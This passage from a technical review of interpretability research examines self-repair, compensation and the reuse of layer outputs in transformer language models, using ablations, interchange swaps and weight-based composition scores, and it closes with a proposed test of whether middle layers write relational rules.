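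Chinchilla 7B had no dropout during training, so dropout can't be the only reason that models learn to compensate. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components and so reward robustness.

They also conclude that layers are loosely coupled, since an ablation changed the direct effects of only a few later layers. For a study of reuse, that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a layer can change a lot in directions that do not affect one token's logit. D(s,l) would register such a change. McGrath and colleagues note that later layers may use features from the ablated layer, and that the compensating layer may replace those features as well as the lost logit.

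### Self-repair of single attention heads

Removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention, so the response might be peculiar to such large changes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. For the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models they used about a million tokens. They applied resample ablation to each head and compared two changes in the logit of the correct next token:

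```
self-repair = change in the final logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If ablation cuts a head's direct effect from 0.5 to 0 but lowers the final logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. To test each head where it affected the output, Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and noisy. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. An average such as the 70% above therefore can't be used to correct the result for an individual prompt.

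Part of the repair involves no response by any later layer. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, then

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect
```

If the logit is 15, the head directly added 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate the typical contribution of normalisation at around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and offer it as a rough indication.

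Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what the head wrote. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the selected cases. The neurons involved varied between prompts.

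Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers repeatedly refine a guess at the next token and several heads in different layers can do the same job. Under this hypothesis, the earliest of these heads normally does the job and writes a signal that it is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job. In GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences with the right name, the later "backup" heads do start copying names when given the stream that the earlier heads receive. However, Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

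### A larger disturbance with a smaller change in output

The more a later layer l compensates for the removal of source layer s, the larger D(s,l) is and the less the model's output changes. Suppose s adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later layer k adds 0.2. If k does not respond when we remove s, D(s,k) is 0 and the logit falls by 1, from 1.2 to 0.2. If k is a backup and raises its contribution to 0.9, D(s,k) is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, but the logit falls by only 0.3, from 1.2 to 0.9.

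Layer k depends on s, but s suppresses it in normal runs. A researcher therefore can't conclude from the output alone that s is unimportant, or from D(s,k) alone that k builds on s to produce the answer. An eraser is also ambiguous. If it cancels whatever the source wrote, its output depends on input-specific content and so meets the definition of reuse, but it does not pass on the source's result.

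Measuring only the effect on the output can also miss real steps in a computation. Mueller re-examined a circuit that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to predict the next number in a numbered list. In the original analysis, researchers had selected components by their effect on the prediction, and one important component in layer 3 appeared to have no inputs. Mueller instead measured effects on that component and found its inputs. Features for individual numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. This result supports measuring the response of a later component, as D(s,l) does, as well as the change in the final prediction.

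### Compensation as a fixed response to a dose

An ablation compares a model with a component present and with it removed, so it cannot show whether a compensating component switches on after the loss or was responding to the removed component all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, try to distinguish these possibilities by changing the component gradually.

They gave four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, factual statements to judge as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers call these neurons the core. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the other member of the pair. Its activation at dose λ is

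```
m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2
Δ = a(x′) − a(x)
a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ
```

At a dose of 1, the neuron has its normal value. At 0, its value is halfway between its values for the two statements, and at −1, it has its value for the opposite statement.

On this scale, the dose from an ordinary ablation varies widely with the neuron's activations on the two statements. Suppose a core neuron is at 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, well past the value for the false one. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which doubles the normal signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation with a dataset average of 4.5 gives a dose of 0.25 on the true statement. For a pair with activations of 4.1 and 3.9, the same average gives a dose of 5 because the two values are close together.

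At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later component contributed. They use the word direction for such a component, usually a single neuron with the fixed vector that it writes. They replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement at the matching dose, and recorded how much the margin between the right and wrong verdict fell. A positive contribution E supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. They propose that

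```
E(λ) = own + γ · λ
```

where own is the part that does not depend on the core's signal and γ measures how strongly the core affects the direction's contribution. They call a direction a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. In a normal run, where the dose is 1, the direction contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it opposes the verdict. It contributes +0.5 at a dose of 0 and +2.5 at a dose of −1. An ordinary ablation would show the direction switching from opposing the verdict to supporting it, although its contribution changes linearly with the dose throughout. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a loss would instead stay at −1.5 as the dose began to fall, and then rise.

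Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core could affect. γ differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the directions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted these new values with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The typical error was 9% of the range of a direction's contribution. The formula needs separate own values for true and false statements. With a single value, the held-out R² for Mistral was −0.41, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

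From this they argue that deletion removes an opposition that was already present rather than activating a backup. Other evidence supports this view. The size of γ tended to be larger for directions whose input weights aligned with what the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, this alignment predicted the direction's effect in a normal run about equally well, so it is not specific to compensation. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they audited.

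The straight lines are good evidence against a sharp switch shared by all prompts, but weaker evidence about any single prompt, because the fitted points are averages over many pairs. If each prompt had its own switch at a different dose, the average could still change gradually. The count of 68 refers to slopes that differ from zero. It does not show that a line fit better than every other smooth curve in each case, and the researchers acknowledge that their test with intermediate doses cannot exclude such curves.

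The scope is also narrow, since the main experiments cover one true-or-false task, with the verdict at a single token. In a second test, on the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. For the main task, the researchers chose directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. The law also applies only to doses between −1 and 1, the range of natural activations. Responses levelled off outside that range, and skipping a layer can push many neurons beyond it at once.

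If the account holds for whole layers, a disturbance caused by compensation reflects a dependence that exists in normal runs, so D(s,l) is a more reliable measure of dependence. But if a backup switches on only after the ablation, the disturbance comes from a mechanism that the model was not using before.

### Removing layers together or in sequence

The direct way to reveal effects hidden by redundancy is joint ablation, which removes several layers in the same run. In the first example, removing both sources raises the disturbance from 0 to 1. Ahmad and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect in models with two core neurons. At low doses, disturbing both neurons changed the later directions by more than the sum of the separate effects, evidently because when only one was disturbed, the other still carried part of the signal. Removing MambaVision's attention mixers as a group also did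 far more damage than their individual effects would suggest.

Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. An 80-layer model has

```
pairs:    80 · 79 / 2        =  3,160
triples:  80 · 79 · 78 / 6   = 82,160
```

Testing single layers takes 80 runs of the model per prompt, and each combination of layers needs its own run for every prompt. With ten prompts, the pairs take 31,600 runs and the triples 821,600. The local test needs less computation for pairs because it recomputes only the reader. There are 82,160 ways to choose two sources and a later reader, and computing that many single layers takes about as much computation as 1,027 full runs per prompt.

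Sequential ablation needs fewer runs. The researcher removes the layer with the largest effect, keeps it out and tests the remaining layers again. Ten rounds in an 80-layer model take 80 + 79 + … + 71 = 755 runs per prompt. The method suits preemption. In the backup example, removing layer k alone lowers the logit by 0.2, but removing it after s lowers the logit by a further 0.9, and this larger effect identifies k as a backup. Ahmad and colleagues mention concurrent work by Gong and colleagues that finds backup components in this way.

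A sequential search can fail completely with overdetermination. In the first example, both initial effects are 0, so there is no reason to start with either source. Mueller recommends searching over sets of components and also intervening in the opposite direction, by activating a component where it is normally inactive. For layers, this suggests removing a whole block and putting one layer back at a time. In the example, the reader adds 0 when both sources are gone and 1 when either is restored, so each source is sufficient. An 80-layer model has only 77 blocks of four consecutive layers, so testing every block is practical as a first pass. This will miss redundant layers that are far apart, unless a probe or a specific hypothesis suggests which ones to remove together.

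Joint effects need the same controls as single ones, because removing more layers also disturbs the model more. Khan and colleagues removed the 80 heads that most promoted the name in Laya. On the held-out question types, the model then followed misplaced names 29.4% of the time, down from 75.0%, but its accuracy with the original names also fell, from 90.3% to 41.9%. When 80 random heads were removed instead, the model followed misplaced names 66.8% of the time and its accuracy was 85.2%, on average. The chosen heads clearly mattered, but with accuracy so low, much of the change may come from general damage. As in MambaVision, the size-matched null for a group of layers should apply the same shuffle to every layer.

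Comparing the changes in c_l as vectors is also safer than adding up disturbances. Suppose removing layer s changes c_l by (1, 0), removing layer t changes it by (0, 1), and removing both changes it by (1, 1). The effects add up exactly, but the lengths are 1, 1 and 1.41, so subtracting the separate lengths from the joint one gives −0.59 and wrongly suggests an interaction. Subtracting the separate vectors from the joint one leaves a remainder of zero. A vector remainder clearly larger than under the null is evidence that the two layers interact, and if each separate change is small, redundancy is a likely reason.

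The claim that late layers do not build on each other rests on skipping them one at a time, so it is worth testing by skipping several together. The upper half of an 80-layer model contains 37 overlapping blocks of four consecutive layers. If skipping a whole block still disturbs the layers above it very little, redundancy within the block can't explain the small effects of skipping its layers individually.

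## Testing whether a later layer uses the content an earlier layer wrote

Removing layers, alone or in blocks, can show that a later layer responds when something is missing. To show that it reuses what an earlier layer wrote, a researcher has to change that content, keep everything else as natural as possible, and check that the later layer's response changes in the way expected from the new content.

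### Swapping one piece of content

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the one the model computes on another input. It resembles resample ablation, except that the researcher chooses the other input and so knows what should happen. Applied to a layer's contribution, it works as follows:

1. Choose a base prompt and a partner that differ in one variable. In "a=1+4, c=a+2, c=" and "a=3+4, c=a+2, c=", the variable is a, which is 5 in the base and 7 in the partner. Both prompts have a "4" where the first sum is complete, so a swap at that token does not change which token the source layer was processing.
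2. Run both prompts normally and record the contributions of source layer s and reader layer l. An asterisk marks the values from the partner.
3. Go back to the base prompt. In the input of layer l alone, replace c_s at the "4" with c_s*, and recompute layer l.
4. At the "2", where the reader should use the sum, compare the change in its contribution with the difference between its contributions in the two normal runs.
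5. Repeat the swap with a control partner that has the same value of the variable, such as "a=2+3, c=a+2, c=", where a is again 5.

In symbols, with c̃_l for the reader's contribution after the swap:

```
new input to layer l:   h_l − c_s + c_s*
observed change:        Δ = c̃_l − c_l
predicted change:       δ = c_l* − c_l
match:                  m = (Δ · δ) / (δ · δ)
```

The dot multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. A match of 1 means the swap moved the reader's output all the way to what it writes for the partner, and 0 means the output did not move in that direction. Suppose the reader writes (3, 4) on the base and (3, 8) on the partner, so δ is (0, 4). If the swap makes it write (3, 7), the match is 12/16 = 0.75. If the swap makes it write (6, 4), the match is 0. The disturbance D(s,l) is 3/5 = 0.6 in both cases, because both changes have length 3 and the normal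 contribution has length 5.

The match doesn't measure changes in other directions, so the researcher should also report the cosine between Δ and δ. A change of (30, 3) would still give a match of 0.75, but the cosine would be only 0.10, which suggests a malfunction.

The partner's contribution at the "4" may record the first number, 3, as well as the sum, 7, so the control partner changes both numbers but keeps the sum. If it moves the reader along δ as far as the main partner does, the reader is responding to something other than the sum.

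Comparing the reader with its own normal behaviour also reveals erasers. In the earlier example, layer k cancels whatever layer s writes, so layer l outputs 1 + x_s + x_k, which is always 1. If x_s is 1 on the base and 5 on the partner, the predicted change is 0. But swapping x_s only at the input of l gives 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, because k has cancelled the old value and not the new one. A change in the reader's output when the predicted change is 0 is a sign of this mismatch. The match is undefined when δ is 0, so the researcher should report these pairs separately.

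As in resample ablation, the swapped vector can conflict with the rest of the base run, or the swap can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use, so the clamping test is still worth running. A low match is also ambiguous, because another layer may have written the 5 as well. The later layer then receives both a 5 and a 7, and the researcher has to swap both contributions.

### Signals between attention heads in GPT-2

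*Talking Heads* describes in detail a case of one component using what another wrote. It studies individual attention heads in two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, and starts from a mechanism that earlier researchers had traced. On the prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". A head in layer 3 detects that "John" is a repeat. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read this signal and write one of their own. A mover head in layer 9 copies a name to the output. The inhibition heads' signal enters the mover head's query and lowers its attention to the repeated name.

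The researchers first looked for these connections in the weights. They used the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

```
CS(W1, W2) = ‖W1 W2‖_F / (‖W1‖_F · ‖W2‖_F)
```

W1 is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes. W2 is the matrix the later head uses to read, either to compare queries with keys or to produce its output. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads from none of the directions in which the earlier head writes. It can reach 1 if the earlier head writes in a single direction and the later head reads only from that direction.

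For whole heads in GPT-2, the score was too noisy to use because heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. Even a real connection can have a low score. If a head writes equally strongly in 64 perpendicular directions and a later head reads only one of them, the score is 1/√64 = 0.125, although the connection along that direction is perfect.

The researchers therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, which each read one direction and write one direction and which sum to the original matrix. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the head's average. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant component too, so the signal to the mover head's query takes up one dimension per head. The signal from the repeat detector to the inhibition heads' values takes up two dimensions.

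The method failed for keys. No component stood out when the researchers tested a head in layer 4 that attends to the previous token and an induction head in layer 5 that uses its output. Induction heads are the standard example of one layer using another's output, so finding no outlier is poor evidence that two heads do not communicate.

To check that the query components matter, the researchers deleted them from the weights one at a time and measured the mover head's attention to the right name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the top-scoring component of one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though one of the four heads had little effect on its own. Keeping only the top-scoring component in each head lowered the difference from 0.7 to about 0.3. Keeping only the largest component in each head left a difference of just 0.04, so the score captures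 something that size alone does not.

They also replaced a head's output with a vector along its component's direction and varied the vector's length and sign, on 200 prompts with the names in either order. At one end of the range the mover head avoided the first name, and at the other it avoided the second, regardless of which name was correct. Random heads and other components did not have this effect. This is close to the evidence needed to show reuse, because the later head responded as the inserted content predicted. It also shows that the content is the position of a name in the sentence rather than the name itself.

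Finally, the researchers swapped the components' values between nearly identical prompts. On average, the swap removed 97.5% of the gap between the logits of the two names, but it changed the answer to the other name on only 35% of prompts. On the same two measures, a baseline in earlier work by Makelov and colleagues scored −8% and 0%, and a direction optimised for the task scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The swap left the two names' logits nearly equal on average, so these few dimensions carry much of the signal but probably not all of it.

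None of these interventions changes only the mover head's input. A new output in layer 7 also reaches layer 8, which could pass the effect on to the mover head. The composition score makes a direct connection plausible, and a swap restricted to the mover head's query would test it.

The same signal affects another task, in which the model reads a list of objects, then the same list with one object missing, and has to name the missing one. The researchers set components of three inhibition heads to values that suited the correct answer's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and with eight it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's level with four. Because the researchers chose the values using the correct answer, the improvement shows that later heads can follow the signal, but not that the model normally writes the right one. With nine or ten objects, the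 regions of the space that stood for each object became small and fragmented, which may be one reason the model struggles with long lists.

### A map of possible connections

Wang applied the composition score to whole models, computing it for every pair of components in which one writes to the stream and a later one reads from it. Wang calls this score the coupling coefficient. The components include heads, single MLP neurons and the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The models are GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has about 630 million possible connections, and the calculation takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

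If the directions were random, the squared coefficient would average 1/d, where d is the number of entries in the stream. GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so this corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.036. In the trained models, 70% to 89% of head connections were more than two standard deviations from chance. Some were unusually well aligned, and others were unusually close to right angles, as if training had kept the two heads apart. In untrained models, about 2% to 3% of connections were that far from chance on either side.

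Because so many connections were above chance, Wang mapped only those whose coefficients were exceptional among connections of the same type between layers the same distance apart. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 connections between heads met this standard.

The median link spanned five layers, against four for all possible pairs, and the share of pairs with a link rose from 6.4% in neighbouring layers to 13.9% ten layers apart. Wang concludes that communication is long-range. However, each pair was judged against others at the same distance, so the percentages show that distant pairs stand out more from other distant pairs, not that their connections are stronger. Suppose neighbouring heads typically score 0.10 with a spread of 0.03, and distant heads 0.04 with a spread of 0.01. A distant pair at 0.08 gets a link because it is four spreads above its norm, while a neighbouring pair at 0.15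 does not because it is less than two spreads above its own. When pairs were compared with chance instead, many of the well-aligned ones in GPT-2 small ran from heads in layers 2 to 6 to heads one to three layers above.

Wang validated the map on induction heads, which the method had not used as input. The previous-token head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had the highest key score into every induction head. *Talking Heads* had tested the same head without finding an outlier component. Both results could be true if the key signal is strong but spread over many directions, though neither study tested that.

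A clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five groups, one of which contained all five known induction heads. Wang replaced the outputs of this group's 30 heads with their averages and measured how much the model still gained from seeing a random sequence of 128 tokens a second time. The gain fell by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Removing only the five induction heads reduced the gain by 60.8%, and removing only the other 25 reduced it by 72.9%, so the group contains much redundancy.

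The ablation gave similar results for the main group in five more models, but the controls were not always as clean. In GPT-Neo, random groups matched by layer destroyed 97.1% of the gain, so we can learn little about the chosen group from that result. In Pythia-2.8B, the group held 443 of 1,024 heads, and the layer-matched controls had to include half of them. Controls of the same size drawn from outside the group destroyed only 2.9% of the gain.

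This is good evidence that we can use the weights to identify a set of heads that a model needs for copying. It is weaker evidence about any one connection, because removing a head removes all its connections at once.

Even a correctly mapped link shows only what Wang calls "potential connectivity, not traffic". On a given prompt, the earlier head may attend mostly to the attention sink and write almost nothing. A layer in between may cancel what the earlier head wrote, or the later head may not attend to the relevant token. The coefficient also weights directions by how strongly the matrices use them, regardless of how often real text produces activations along them.

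Wang found that when one neuron's writing direction was closely aligned with another's reading direction, the median absolute correlation between their activity on ordinary text was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is some evidence that neurons pass information to each other, but it does not show that one uses the other's output, because both may be responding to the same earlier layer.

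A more practical use of the weights is to decide which pairs to test with swaps. This is harder in the Llama and Qwen models from the layer-skipping studies, because their rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Talking Heads* gives this as a reason that its query and key scores do not carry over to such models. The Pythia models also use rotary embeddings, but Wang's scores for them leave out the rotation, so strictly they describe a match between tokens at zero distance.

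### How researchers have swapped abstract rules

Zhang and colleagues claim that middle layers write relational structure for later layers to reuse, but the claim still needs a test of this kind. Two studies that used similar word patterns show how to swap such structure.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B prompts with two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and an unfinished third. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time. The researchers then swapped one layer's attention and MLP outputs at one token between ABA and ABB prompts, and let the later layers recompute. This is the interchange intervention on c_s described above, except that the later layers recompute.

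Their prompts separate the rule from the words. An ABA example such as "dog cat dog" in the base prompt becomes "cat dog dog" in its partner, so the last word stays the same but now repeats the second word instead of the first. They also reversed the two words of the unfinished example. If the base ends in "oil pig" and follows ABA, the partner ends in "pig oil" and follows ABB, so the answer to both is "oil". Swapping the partner's stored answer into the base would therefore change nothing, but swapping in its rule should make the model answer "pig".

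They scored each swap by how far it moved the model towards the predicted answer:

```
score = (predicted − original, after the swap)
      − (predicted − original, before the swap)
```

Here "original" is the logit of the base prompt's correct answer and "predicted" is the logit of the answer that the swapped-in rule implies. If the logits for "oil" and "pig" are 10 and 6 before the swap and 7 and 9 after it, the score is 2 − (−4) = 6.

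Swapping the rule worked in early layers at the last word of each example, and in intermediate layers at the end of the prompt. In a separate condition, where the two prompts shared a rule but had different answers, swaps worked in still later layers. Yang and colleagues conclude that early layers convert words to abstract roles, intermediate layers continue the pattern of roles, and later layers look up the matching word. Their plots set negative scores to zero, so they would not show a layer that pushes against the predicted answer.

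This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who say abstract structure forms in the middle layers. But they compared states at the last token of the prompt, where Yang and colleagues also found the rule in intermediate layers. The two results may describe different steps of one process.

A swap can also give a clear negative result. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on the same two patterns. To change the rule, they took the state at the third word in every layer at once, subtracted its average over one pattern and added its average over the other. They then counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other rule would give. This happened for 98% of answers when any word could fill either role in training, but for almost none when each word had a fixed role and the model could rely on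 the words alone. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts was close to perfect in both cases, so only the swap revealed the difference. But because Li and Webb changed the whole stream at that token, their result does not show which layer wrote the rule or which one read it.

### A proposed test of the middle-layer claim

The experiment proposed below was not part of any of these studies. It uses the prompts of Yang and colleagues but measures how individual reader layers respond in Qwen3-8B-Base, the main model in Zhang and colleagues' study.

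| Prompt | Text | Rule | Next word | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | dog, cat, dog. sun, car, sun. oil, pig, | ABA | oil | Receives the swap |
| Target | cat, dog, dog. car, sun, sun. oil, pig, | ABB | pig | Gives the predicted change δ |
| Rule partner | hat, bed, bed. jam, key, key. pig, oil, | ABB | oil | Supplies the other rule |
| Control partner | bed, hat, bed. key, jam, key. pig, oil, | ABA | pig | Supplies the same rule |

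All the words should be single tokens, and the researcher should keep only sets in which the model completes all four prompts correctly. The procedure is then:

1. Run the four prompts normally. For each reader layer, compute δ at the final comma as its contribution on the target minus its contribution on the base.
2. Choose a block of four neighbouring source layers. In the base run, replace the sum of their contributions at the final comma with the sum from the rule partner, in the input of one reader layer above the block. Recompute that reader and calculate the match m.
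3. Do the same with the control partner, using the same δ.
4. Repeat for every block and every reader above it. With 36 layers and nine blocks that do not overlap, this gives 144 combinations.

Swapping blocks makes it less likely that redundant neighbours hide an effect. The examples in the partners share no words with those in the base, so a high match cannot come from content tied to particular words. The reversed endings separate the rule from the answer, since the rule partner has the other rule and the answer "oil", while the control partner has the old rule and the answer "pig". The table uses invented numbers to show four possible results for one block and one reader.

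| m with rule partner | m with control partner | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | The reader uses the rule |
| 0.04 | 0.45 | The reader uses the answer word, not the rule |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | Both swaps move the reader this way, so the rule is not the reason |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | The reader uses neither from this block at this token |

The first result would support the claim if it appeared in several readers above the model's middle blocks, and more strongly than for blocks near the bottom or top. It should also survive the checks from earlier sections, which are freezing the normalisation factors and comparing against a null in which the researcher adds the difference between the two contributions with its channels shuffled.

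The last result, a match near zero for every middle block, would count against the claim only if two further conditions hold. First, a classifier must be able to recover the rule from the middle layers' contributions on these same prompts, since otherwise there was no relational content to swap. Second, replacing the whole stream at the final comma with the stream from the target must give a high match. If it does not, later layers take the rule from an earlier token, and the researcher should repeat the test at the last word of each example. If both conditions hold, the result would mean that the rule is present in what the middle layers write but that later layers do not take it from there.

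The second result would also count against the claim, because a single word is not relational structure. If the match is high only when the partner's examples use the same words as the base, later layers reuse something from the middle layers, but it is tied to those words. If the match is high mainly for early source blocks, that would support reuse of the rule but contradict the claim about where the rule forms.

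It is best to fix the criteria in advance, such as counting a match as negligible if its 95% interval lies below 0.15. If the match has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, 100 sets of prompts give a standard error of 0.05 and an interval of about ±0.10. Readers with a very small δ produce unstable ratios, so it is safer to sum Δ · δ over all prompts and divide by the sum of δ · δ. With 144 combinations, some will look promising by chance, so the researcher should select the promising ones on half of the prompts and test them on the other half.

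To test whether the reuse helps the model do the task, the researcher can make the same swap in the stream itself and let all later layers recompute. If the model uses the rule as expected, the answer should change from "oil" to "pig" with the rule partner and stay "oil" with the control partner.

Word patterns are a narrow test. Zhang and colleagues ran their layer interventions on mathematics problems, where a similar experiment needs pairs of problems that differ in a relation but not in their numbers. For example, "Ann has 5 pens. Tom has 3 more pens than Ann. How many pens does Tom have?" has the answer 8, and changing "more" to "fewer" makes it 2. If middle layers write the relation and later layers reuse it, replacing the middle layers' contributions at the final question mark of the "more" problem with those from the "fewer" problem should move the later layers' contributions towards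 what they write for the "fewer" problem. As a control, using contributions from a problem with different names and objects but the same relation should leave the later layers' contributions close to what they write for the original problem.
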